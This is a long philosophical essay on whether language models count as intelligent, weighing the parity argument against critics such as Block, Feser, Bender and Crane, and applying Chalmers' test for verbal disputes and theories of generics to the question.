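*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) says that this type of argument succeeds only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and is also the better of the two. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which sells language models, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that.

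Critics of this view doubt that explaining a model's answer as next-token prediction rules out explaining it as reasoning. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying that she expected rain, and most people accept both explanations. Similarly, a model that is "only predicting the next token" may also be reasoning. If the text so far is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", then predicting the next word well involves a simple logical inference.

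They also doubt that the mechanical explanation is better. It is simpler, but it would have fitted any output, so it predicts nothing. Their example is a test in which a model must work out where Sally will look for something that Anne moved while Sally was away. If we say that the model passed because it can track what people believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of that ability, and then check whether it does. If we say that it passed by predicting tokens, we can't predict how it will do on the next test.

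Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument sometimes works. A model that says it is in pain has learned from text in which people describe their pain, and this may completely explain its words. But a model can't keep getting new sums right without doing something that amounts to arithmetic.

We also probably don't know the mechanism in the sense Vannacci needs. Belkin, one of Chen's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that researchers were "not completely ignorant", but that their theory was far from matching what the models did. The article concluded that nobody knew exactly how or why deep learning, the technology behind language models, worked. Vannacci grants that the steps behind a particular output are difficult to retrace. Engineers know how they trained a model and what arithmetic it performs, but usually not why that arithmetic produces the right answer. This ignorance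 doesn't show that the model is intelligent.

### Statistical approximation

Marcus wrote his reply to Chen and colleagues with the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro. They accuse Chen's group of confusing increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs were new to them. The three think it would be a mistake to credit the pigeons with abstract thought. That seems fair, although the pigeons were showing some intelligence in the widest sense of the word.

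Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the approximation as a random walk through a network of tokens. Each token is a point, with arrows to the tokens that might follow it and a probability on each arrow. A model writes by moving from point to point, choosing each arrow at random according to these probabilities. True and false sentences are both routes through the network, and nothing in the process distinguishes them. On their account, a bigger model has more accurate probabilities but still produces text in the same way.

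This is a reasonable description of the output, but it leaves out how the model gets the probabilities. In the paper's own formula, they depend on the whole text so far, not just the last token. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the model cannot store the probabilities for all of them and has to compute them each time. If the text is a long equation followed by "x =", the right digit will reliably be the most probable next token only if something in that computation solves the equation. We would learn equally little about the mathematics if we described a mathematician at a keyboard as taking a walk from word to word.

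The paper then lists seven points at which human and machine judgement diverge, from perception to values. On the first, it says that a model reading a transcript may miss a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" because it cannot hear the speaker's tone or see their face. A person reading the same transcript cannot do so either, so a comparison of how the two judge should give both the same information.

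In an experiment by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. According to Marcus and his co-authors, the models often put a source in the same category as people did, but used different criteria. When the evidence about a politically controversial source was limited or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement, and mentioned the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give a confident verdict even when they had read that the matter was uncertain.

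That difference is real, and worrying if people rely on models to check the news, but it is a difference in behaviour. Confidence is part of an answer, and the researchers found the difference by looking at answers. Chen and colleagues could count the result against the models' practical reasoning without changing their method. The result would support Block's conclusion only if the models had also expressed the right amount of doubt and we still had grounds to deny that they were judging anything.

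Some of what Marcus and his co-authors wrote in early 2026 is now out of date. They said that models had proved only isolated open problems, some of them more obscure than difficult, and mainly by searching through and recombining existing techniques. They also said that models struggled with long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's later results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have made both claims outdated. Their claim that models depend on people to set tasks and correct them is still true of the Riemann proof, which Alpöge steered, but most of OpenAI's results needed a person only to pose the problem. Their evidence that AI could do only a small part of most jobs came from 2023 studies, which predate the models of 2026. Their complaints that models are unreliable and lack lasting goals are less outdated.

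Sceptics Landgrebe and Smith (2026) were still making a similar case in the autumn. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that models often score highly because their training data contained the tests. They cite an OpenAI audit of a popular programming benchmark, which found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Reproducing memorised solutions is the closest that real models come to Block's table. But the audit also found that some tests rejected correct programs, which would have made the models look worse than they were. And no model could have memorised the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared six weeks after their paper.

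Their main argument is mathematical. A system that learns from data can rely on what it has learned only if the future resembles the past, and they say human life does not follow such stable patterns. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. So a claim can be true of the average but false of almost every individual case. However, people also have to learn from the past in this unpredictable world. If that doesn't prevent them from being intelligent, we need a further reason to think it prevents machines from being intelligent.

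### Imitation and the real thing

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, does not think the question is about evidence. He accuses Chen and colleagues of defining intelligence so loosely that a mere imitation would meet the definition, like a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that his pyrite is gold. In his view, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language follows from this ability but is not the same thing.

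Feser is also sure that computers lack intelligence. He compares AI to stage magic. However good Penn and Teller become, we know they aren't doing real magic, because sleight of hand and illusion could never produce it. We don't reach this conclusion by weighing rival explanations of the show. In the same way, Feser says, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters skilfully can seem to grasp the concept. More data would only make the illusion more convincing.

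The analogy works for magic because we know that real magic, if it existed, would not use hidden wires. We are much less sure which mechanisms real intelligence could not use. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals that reach them, and people somehow understand what words mean. Feser has an answer because he defends a traditional view that the human intellect is not wholly physical, but readers who don't share that view have no reason to accept the analogy. If we take his definition without that view, it seems researchers could investigate whether a network forms abstract concepts.

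One of Feser's readers asked whether there was anything a computer could never do because it lacked intelligence. Another replied that this missed the point, because a machine would not understand what it was doing, however impressive the results. If that is Feser's position, the mathematics of 2026 is not evidence against it, and we could not use his kind of intelligence to predict anything a machine will or won't do.

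### Ways of thinking that are not human

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) agree with Block that the process matters but think critics often draw the wrong conclusion from this. They use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean the assumption that if a model does as well as people by a different method, that method can't be general and the model isn't really competent.

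Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be able to add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. But they say that a model that had learned a general procedure for adding would be able to add, even if no human uses that procedure. They think it matters whether the procedure is general and flexible, not whether it resembles ours. We already take this view of pocket calculators, which add in binary.

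This makes Block's "richness" somewhat more specific, and it casts doubt on Maudlin's requirement that a machine produce its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours. If "appropriately" means only that both methods are general, Maudlin agrees with Millière and Rathkopf. If it means more, Maudlin has to explain why an adding procedure that works for every sum should count for less because people don't use it.

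They also describe research that illustrates the difference between a table and a procedure. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, the kind we use with clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks memorised some of the answers in their training examples and also developed a general method that worked for other sums. For a while, the memorised answers interfered with the method, so the networks still did badly on new sums. They improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Anyone who judged the networks only by their scores before then would have missed the general method they had already learned.

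### What looking inside could settle

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. Their findings could matter to Block and Maudlin, who both want to know how a machine gets its answers. The most persuasive finding would be that a leading model uses the same general procedures across many kinds of problem, including problems unlike any in its training data. The addition experiments show what this would look like, but they involved small networks and a single narrow task. If Maudlin also wants the model's method to resemble ours, we can't make that comparison until neuroscientists work out the human method.

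Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that a language model has no internal means of telling a true continuation from a false one. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's internal activity changes when it is about to write something false, and whether that activity affects what it writes. The same method might explain the overconfident verdicts on news sources. The defect could be that a model never registers uncertainty, or that it registers uncertainty but leaves it out of its answer.

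Evidence about how the models work internally could also count against them. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that they may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. If researchers found that this happened because a model had a separate stored pattern for each wording, its good answers would be a much weaker guide to how it would handle anything new. Chen and colleagues would then have to lower their estimate of its depth, even though they don't require a humanlike mind. Their case would suffer much less if researchers found a hidden general ability that something else was disrupting, as in the addition networks.

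Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find what looks like a meaningful pattern in a network even when the network makes little use of it. A better test is to alter the pattern and see whether the network's answers change as expected.

Vannacci's standard requires behaviour that a model's known mechanism cannot explain, so it would become harder to meet as researchers learned more about the mechanism. Feser and Pelczar would not change their minds whatever the researchers found, since Feser believes that no computation amounts to understanding, and Pelczar believes that the mechanism makes no difference as long as the responses are the same.

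## The view that the word is too unclear to settle anything

Feser and Pelczar's disagreement may be partly about the word "intelligence" rather than about language models. Some people go further and say the word is too unclear for the question to have an answer.

### No single scale

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, made this case in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. Crane says that "intelligent" is a word of assessment, like "moral" or "rational". Someone who thinks badly is still thinking, so not all thinking is intelligent. What counts as intelligent also depends on the situation. A person who is hopeless at logic may be very good at dealing with people, and we call this emotional intelligence without supposing that it has some hidden nature. IQ tests cover a narrow range of abilities, and Crane regards calling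 those abilities "intelligence" as a mere stipulation. He infers that intelligence has no general nature for AI researchers to discover and then build, and that there is no single scale of intelligence running from a bacterium up to the philosopher David Chalmers. Without such a scale, he says, there is no such thing as superintelligence either.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose Ann scores 7 for logic and 3 for tact, while Bob scores 4 and 8. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each ability, and Crane is right that we can't learn the correct weights from facts about Ann or Bob. But Carol, who scores 9 for both, ranks above them whatever the weights are. Similarly, a machine far above the best humans in almost every area would rank above them on almost any weighting.

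Some policy proposals now seem to assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour a shared cap on the intelligence of AI systems, which labs would raise only once new safeguards were in place. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity was "what the tests test". Still, labs could limit one ability at a time, such as breaking into computers, which would require only a scale for each ability.

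The parity argument also doesn't need a scale, because it only concerns whether something is intelligent. Crane's first step is a bigger problem for it. If "intelligent" is praise for how someone did something, then "humans are intelligent" resembles "humans are punctual", which is true of some people some of the time. Chen and colleagues could reply that they mean a capacity, which people have even when they do something badly. Crane accepts that there are real questions about cognitive capacities, so Chen and colleagues could ask whether language models have the capacities that let humans think.

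Crane has doubts about the word "intelligence", but he is not neutral about whether language models have minds. He agrees with Arnold's summary of his position, that anything with a mind must have a single point of view and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once does not have one.

### A name for many technologies

The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", objects to the whole phrase "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy coined it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. He and his co-authors needed a name for a diverse set of problems that would appeal to funders and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

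People now apply the term "artificial intelligence" to language models and to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces. Bender says that engineers built each of these separate systems for its own purpose. Because they share a name, people imagine one thing that does all of it and must therefore be able to learn flexibly. Attempts to define the term more exactly tend to fall back on human intelligence, which Bender also considers ill-defined and traces to race science and the belief that a single number can represent a person's abilities. She concludes that people who discuss AI without a working definition for their purpose risk incoherence.

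The origin of a word tells us little about whether it is useful. "Vitamin" comes from the mistaken belief that all vitamins were amines, and nutritionists still use it. Bender's point about separate systems is better, since it would be wrong to credit a chatbot with the achievements of a protein-folding program. But the parity argument is about language models, a fairly specific technology, and the same language model can translate, write software and explain a chess opening. Her point about human intelligence is harder to answer. If the word is ill-defined for humans, step 1 of the parity argument is unclear, but so is the claim that language models are *not* intelligent.

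Bender can state her own view without the word. She thinks language models only manipulate the form of language, and that readers imagine a mind behind it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) would drop other words as well. They say these systems do not make "mistakes" or actually answer questions, and call the systems "probabilistic automation". That phrase is hardly neutral either, because anyone who adopts it takes a side on how different the systems are from people.

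### From general intelligence to AGI

In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term Magnus thinks has acquired extra meaning because of its history. Companies began to call all sorts of machine learning "AI" for marketing reasons, including neural networks, which Magnus says people did not call AI in the 1990s. Those who meant something grander then needed a new name. People now often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and the term reminds readers of C-3PO and Commander Data. Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but by writing "AGI" they may seem to claim more than they have argued for.

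The Dartmouth proposal included neural networks among its topics, so they seem to have been called AI, lost the label and then got it back. This fits Bender's observation that researchers often drop the label when AI goes out of fashion.

In an abstract that appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni use "strategic polysemy" for terms that combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader, more human one. Their examples include "hallucination" and "agent". "AGI" can work in the same way if an author defends the modest meaning while readers understand the grand one.

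Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by dropping "AGI" without weakening their argument. Magnus also objects, more basically, that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, and that people who treat it as one thing get confused, as the history of intelligence testing shows. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun also rejects "general" intelligence, but because he thinks human abilities are specialised.) Magnus therefore answers the question in *Nature*'s headline with yes in one sense and no in another. But if we can say what those senses are, the question can be answered for each of them.

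Some evidence also suggests that researchers agree about the word more than one might expect. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. When asked which criteria mattered for intelligence, 86% chose generalization, which the survey explained as handling new types of data and situations, 83% chose adaptability, and 83% chose reasoning. The choices differed little between fields or between universities and industry. Only 29% thought that the language models of the time were intelligent, and for each of the three most popular criteria, between 54% and 59% said that the models lacked it.

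These researchers mostly shared the criteria and disagreed about whether the models met them. Their disagreement therefore seems to be about the models, although two people can both choose "reasoning" and mean different things by it. Another 86 people did not finish the survey, and many of them left just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suggest that those who left found it hard to say what they meant by the word, but people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

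### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers gives a method for finding out whether a disagreement is only about words, and he borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him. Once we distinguish the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

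Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, and preferably its synonyms too.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one and is not itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was about the word.

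If we ban the word "murderer" from an argument about whether someone is a murderer, people can still disagree about whether that person stabbed the victim. But if we ban "planet" from an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything left to disagree about except how astronomers should use the word.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces the word with numbered versions. We could use "intelligence₁" for Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth of abilities, and "intelligence₂" for Feser's power to form abstract concepts and reason with them. Feser could admit that language models have a lot of intelligence₁. If Chen and colleagues admitted that models had no intelligence₂, the dispute would be verbal, and according to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response would be to declare it over. But they would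 probably not admit this, since they treat sensible behaviour as evidence of understanding. They and Feser therefore have a real disagreement, though other people using the same words might have only a verbal one.

The test can go wrong if the banned word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. For example, if a language's only moral word were "good", banning it might leave people unable to state a real moral dispute. "Conscious" might be that basic, but "intelligence" probably isn't, because English has many other words for mental abilities.

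### A believer and a sceptic

Imagine a believer and a sceptic who accept all the same evidence about a language model, from its part in proving the Riemann hypothesis to its failures at naming colors. The believer says the model is intelligent, and the sceptic says it isn't. If we forbid them to use "intelligent", "smart" or "clever", they might still disagree about four things.

| Subject | The believer might say | The sceptic might say | What would help |
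| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | It uses general procedures | It uses many narrow patterns | Experiments on the network |
| Reliability | It will do as well on unfamiliar tasks | It will do much worse on them | New tests, with predictions made in advance |
| Trust | It can run the payroll with occasional checks | A person should approve every payment | Weighing the cost of errors and deciding who answers for them |
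| Moral standing | We could wrong it | We could no more wrong it than a spreadsheet | No agreed test exists |

They can disagree about how reliable the model will be because the results they share are all from the past. Suppose the believer expects one wrong payslip in 1,000 and the sceptic expects one in 50. At a firm with 2,000 employees, that is the difference between 2 and 40 wrong payslips a month, and the firm could find out who is right by running the model alongside its old system. They can also disagree about trust, since both might expect 2 wrong payslips but differ on whether that is acceptable when nobody can explain what went wrong.

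Moral standing is even more separate. Most people think it is wrong to be cruel to a mouse, for reasons unrelated to how well it solves problems. If moral standing depends on feeling, test scores can't be used to determine whether a model has it. The believer could also accept that the model is very able and still give it no moral standing.

Banning the word "intelligence" removes much of the usual argument. Two people who disagree can no longer argue about whether the model's results add up to intelligence. They also can't argue about whether it is really intelligent or only seems to be, unless one of them can say what difference this makes to how the model works, what it will do or how we should treat it. The complaint that people keep raising the standard also disappears, as does most of Marcus's charge that Chen and colleagues redefined AGI.

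Suppose the two came to agree on all four subjects, but one insisted they still disagreed about whether the model was intelligent. Chalmers thinks the only remaining question would be how people use the word or ought to use it. He sees no value in answering that question unless we care about the language itself or something practical depends on the answer.

Sometimes the word's meaning does have practical consequences, for instance when the word is in a law or a contract. Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until it achieved AGI, so the meaning of "AGI" could have been worth a lot of money. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition was unchanged. In April they announced that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Both Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft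 (2026) take this to mean that the AGI condition is gone. In effect, the companies replaced the word with a date and a sum of money.

### Vague words that work

One reply to Crane, Bender and Magnus is that many vague words are useful. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and viruses are hard to classify, but everyone knows that a dog is alive and a brick is not. A doctor can tell a patient that her health has improved without a scale that ranks a diabetic marathon runner against someone with a bad back. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, think that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits (something like what philosophers call a cluster concept), but they also call it a helpful shorthand, "like life and time".

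The reply answers anyone who says we need a definition before we can call humans intelligent, and it supports Chen and colleagues' decision to start from clear cases. It gives less support to step 4, because language models are not a clear case. The word "life" is least useful in disputed cases such as viruses, where it is more useful to say that they have genes and evolve but cannot reproduce without a host cell.

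Desmond and Haslam also explain that the shorthand works for people because the traits usually come together, so if someone speaks fluently, we can assume they can also plan dinner. Desmond and Haslam warn against making the same assumption about animals. A California ground squirrel chews up old rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its body to disguise its scent, which looks clever, but the same squirrel freezes in front of a car. Language models are similarly uneven, so calling a model intelligent tells us less about what else it can do than calling a new colleague intelligent does.

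In *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry sees a similar danger in calling people intelligent. If a politician calls an ally intelligent, voters may assume that the ally is also witty, careful, observant and wise. Curry accepts that "intelligent" can be accurate, but thinks a more precise word is always available. Using a more precise word is a good idea when describing language models too.

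### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Another reply is that we can choose between definitions by asking which best serves our purposes. Chalmers himself recommends asking what role we want a thing to play and then looking for whatever can play it. An employer may want "intelligent" to mean able to learn unfamiliar work. A regulator worried about cyberattacks may want it to mean able to do difficult and dangerous things, even if the machine does them with a look-up table. A psychologist who uses models to study human thought needs a machine that works somewhat as we do, so Maudlin's demand for similarity is reasonable for that purpose.

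This reply shows that arguing about a definition need not be a waste of time. It is not much of an objection to Bender, who asks for working definitions herself. It also doesn't give a single verdict on language models. Step 2 of the parity argument refers to "a correct definition", but the employer, the regulator and the psychologist each have a different one, and the same model could meet the first two and fail the third. People can also choose a purpose that suits them, such as one that calls for a loose definition if they sell language models, or a strict one if they have called the models stupid for years.

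Whatever the purpose, we still need a reason to treat people and machines differently. An employer who wants to know whether a model can learn unfamiliar work should hold it to the same standard as a new recruit, or explain why the job requires more of a machine. This holds even if the employer never uses the word "intelligent" and asks only whether the model can do the accounts.

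## What including humans commits a definition to

The parity argument starts from the claim that humans are intelligent. This could mean that every human is intelligent, that a typical adult is, or that humans are an intelligent kind of creature. Each reading places a different requirement on a definition of intelligence.

### Three readings of "humans are intelligent"

The sentence resembles "dogs have four legs", which is true even though some dogs have three. Linguists call such sentences generics. They generalise about a group without specifying how many members the generalisation covers, and that number is a poor guide to whether they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that we accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. We accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about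 1% of ticks carry it, and reject "humans are right-handed" although over 90% of humans are.

Some theories explain generics by what is normal. According to one, "dogs have four legs" is true if each dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it, so a dog that lost a leg in an accident is not a counterexample. The theory works less well for "ticks carry Lyme disease", since it isn't normal for a tick to carry the disease. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes a rival idea, that people accept a generic more readily when the feature matters to them, especially if it could harm them.

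The normality theory fits "humans are intelligent" rather well. A newborn will be able to reason if things go normally, and someone who suffered severe brain damage at birth would have been able to reason without it. The theory also explains why we can reasonably expect a new colleague to be able to reason, just as we expect an unseen dog to have four legs, and why we stop expecting this if we learn otherwise. But the generic supports such expectations only about humans, so it gives us no reason to expect anything of a language model.

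In *Apprehending Human Form*, the philosopher Michael Thompson (2007) imagines a naturalist who discovers a new jellyfish and writes that its egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult. Very few of the eggs do. If even a sizeable proportion did, the seas would soon fill with jellyfish. The naturalist's statement therefore describes how the species lives rather than what usually happens to its eggs. First Things' *Humans Have 32 Teeth, and Other Moral Statements* discusses a similar example from Philippa Foot, "human beings have 32 teeth". This is false of many humans and of the average human, but dentists still find it useful.

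According to Thompson, such statements about a kind also set a standard for its members, but only for them. The naturalist at first mistakes the new jellyfish for a familiar species, and by that species' standard it looks badly deformed, but it is a healthy member of its own species with a few broken tentacles. If "humans are intelligent" is a statement of this sort, we can say that a person who cannot reason lacks something people normally have. But the statement sets no standard for what a machine should be able to do, because a machine is neither a good nor a bad specimen of a human.

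The reading we choose affects which conditions step 3 removes. Suppose someone proposes that an intelligent being must be able to learn a new card game from an explanation. A newborn can't do this, so if every human is intelligent, we have to drop the condition. We can keep it if only the typical adult has to qualify, or if the claim is about humans as a kind, since a newborn belongs to a kind whose members normally learn to do such things. We can't require the ability to prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove on any of the three readings, because neither newborns nor typical adults can do that.

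It would be unfair to drop the card-game condition because newborns can't meet it and then conclude that language models are intelligent in the way an ordinary adult is. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this. They compare models with "individual humans", and when they reject perfection as a requirement, they cite the limits of specialists, who are capable adults. Their argument fits best if "humans" means typical adults, and that reading commits them to requiring the abilities a typical adult has.

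People sometimes call humans intelligent for a collective achievement instead, such as going to the moon. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, stress that humans owe symphonies and scientific theories to large communities that share knowledge, mostly through writing. They also note that we don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, because evolution gave that skill to nearly all pigeons. Most of the credit for going to the moon belongs to no single person. A typical adult could not get there alone, and it would be odd to require more of a language model than of that adult.

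The parity argument's conclusion, "Language models are intelligent", is also a generic. It leaves open how many of them are, and Chen and colleagues based their judgment on the most capable ones. *Generics in science communication* reports an experiment in which readers took generic scientific conclusions to apply more widely than conclusions in the past tense. A reader of that conclusion may therefore think the cheap chatbot on a shop's website has abilities that only a few leading models have.

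### Infants, disability and the argument from marginal cases

Many people want the every-human reading because it seems wrong to leave anyone out. Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about animals. *The Argument from Marginal Cases* (Tanner, 2011) starts with the claim that animals have no moral status because they are not rational. In the argument, infants and people with very severe cognitive disabilities are not rational either, yet we think they matter morally. So we must either grant that animals may matter too or deny that these humans do. Some philosophers reject the term "marginal cases" and the comparison with animals.

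If a definition of intelligence sets a standard of ability low enough for every human to meet, many animals will meet it too. Raising the standard enough to exclude those animals would also exclude some humans. A newborn can feed, cry and learn to recognise a voice. If that is enough for intelligence, a language model might well qualify, but calling it intelligent would be much less interesting because a dog would qualify too.

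We could instead include newborns because of their potential, for example, rather than what they can do now. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that having the potential for a quality does not entitle someone to the treatment we give those who actually have it. DiSilvestro (2010), in *Not Just Damaged Goods*, goes beyond ordinary potential and argues that even the most severely disabled humans still have the typical human capacities. These capacities are "higher-order", meaning roughly that a person can have the capacity to acquire an ability without having the ability. An untrained neural network can also acquire abilities, through training. Anyone who uses this idea to define intelligence must either count the network as intelligent before it has learned anything or explain why only a living organism's capacity to learn counts.

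Another candidate is the normal condition of the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* quotes T. M. Scanlon's view that we owe justification at least to beings "of a kind that is normally capable" of attitudes that respond to reasons. This norm is not an average, and an individual who doesn't meet it still belongs to the kind. Jeff McMahan replies that it is mysterious how facts about some individuals could determine how we should treat others who are different.

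Philosophers still disagree about whether McMahan's objection works in ethics, but it is hard to resist when applied to ability. A baby can't add just because other people can, though their skill may give us a reason to protect the baby. So if we call every human intelligent because humans are a reasoning kind, we include babies without requiring them to do anything. Membership on this basis sets no standard of performance, so a machine can't qualify by performing well.

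We also don't need to call newborns intelligent to treat them as equals. Philosophers usually treat full moral status as something a being either has or lacks. John Rawls compared this sort of property to being inside a circle, where points near the edge are inside just as much as points near the centre. Someone can hold that all humans have full moral status for reasons unrelated to how well they can reason, and use "intelligent" only to describe an ability. This seems safer than making anyone's rights depend on a definition that people are trying to extend to software.

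It is also hard to know whether a particular person lacks an ability. Tests can miss unusual or nonverbal forms of thought, and people who live or work with severely disabled people often notice preferences and moods that strangers don't. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone is as limited as the people in the philosophers' examples, while McMahan thinks it very likely that some people are.

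### The missing sufficient condition

From here on, "humans" means typical adults. A definition of intelligence that includes them cannot require anything they lack. This is the only constraint, because requiring a definition to include humans does not restrict what else it includes or excludes.

The definition "a living thing that solves problems" includes typical adults without requiring them to be perfect or to do every task. It excludes language models because they aren't alive. Someone who adopts it can accept steps 1 to 3 of the parity argument and reject step 4, because being alive is one of the demands that remain. The definition "solves problems and has a mother" also includes humans and excludes language models, so definitions of this kind are easy to produce.

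The argument therefore needs the extra premise that any condition people meet and language models fail is irrelevant to intelligence. We can't establish this by listing more human failings, because humans meet the disputed conditions. The corresponding dispute in the debate about animals is over Tanner's question of whether species is a relevant difference.

Chen and colleagues' imagined alien is a weaker objection to requiring life than to requiring a humanlike mind, because the alien is presumably alive and so satisfies "a living thing that solves problems". To remove the condition, they would need a clear example of something intelligent that isn't alive. The best available candidate is a language model, but whether language models are intelligent is the question in dispute.

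A better reason to call the condition arbitrary is that being alive seems irrelevant to intelligence. Suppose two assistants have handled a firm's tax returns equally well for years, and the owner learns that one of them is a program. That might affect how the owner treats the program or who is liable for errors. But if being alive made no difference to how either assistant solved a tax problem, it is hard to see why it should determine which of them was intelligent.

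Another reason is that including material in a definition can make the question pointless. Millière and Rathkopf warn that if we define human abilities partly by their physical implementation, a model running on silicon logically cannot have them. No experiment could then change the answer. This is a good objection to someone who presents the result as a discovery about machines, but a weaker one to someone who openly wants a word for living problem-solvers, because many words exclude things by their material. For example, we know without an experiment that a wax apple isn't an apple.

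Defenders of language models can also ask where the critics' conditions come from. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers the charge of redefining the word by saying that it has no agreed definition. According to the paper, people judging intelligence first rule out things with too little capacity, such as rocks and rivers, and then look for many different correct responses, ignoring rephrasings of earlier ones. Whether the thing is alive is not a criterion in this account. The paper then claims that if intelligence is a natural kind, its formula measures that kind. This doesn't follow, because a formula based on responses could easily miss whatever makes something a member of the kind.

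*Language Models Model Language* (2025) makes a related objection to linguists who say that models lack "deep structure" or "grounded meaning", arguing that these are requirements of the linguists' own theories. But the paper also relies on a theory. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in treating language as the totality of texts, organised by frequency, which favours systems that learn from texts. Nobody in this dispute has found a sufficient condition by looking at humans alone, because every condition depends on a view about which human features are important.

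There are also serious reasons for keeping a condition that models fail. The best reason to require being alive is probably that an organism's problems are its own. A crow goes hungry if it can't work out how to reach an insect, but nothing comparable happens to a model that fails to fix a spreadsheet. This somewhat supports the view that intelligence belongs to whoever has the goal. But it is a reason to require having something at stake, and an accountant can do a client's taxes intelligently with little at stake in the result.

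*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) offers a reason based on what it takes to participate in a language game, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a practice in which words have a use. It argues that in a conversation with a model, only the human means anything or can answer for what they say, and that this does not depend on the current state of the technology. If I promise to return your ladder and don't, you can blame me. It is unclear how anyone could hold a chatbot, rather than the company that runs it, to a promise. This may be a good reason to say that models don't make promises, but requiring intelligent beings to be answerable in this way excludes too much, because we can't hold crows or one-year-olds to promises either.

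Pothos and Widdows begin with the most distinctive human achievements and ask what made them possible. They name language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They think many animals have all of these except complex language, whereas chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness. These conditions aren't arbitrary, because they are meant to explain those achievements, but this also means evidence can count against them. The achievements include complex scientific theories, and since Pothos and Widdows wrote, a model without a body has disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. That suggests at least some intellectual achievements don't require a body, unless the bodies of the people who wrote the training text count.

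In the survey by Højer and colleagues, only 23% of respondents considered embodiment important to intelligence, while 53% said that language models lacked it. Of the ten criteria, it was the only one that more respondents said models lacked than considered important. A survey can't show that bodies are irrelevant to intelligence, but this one suggests that most researchers don't consider having a body, the most obvious difference between people and models, part of what the word means.

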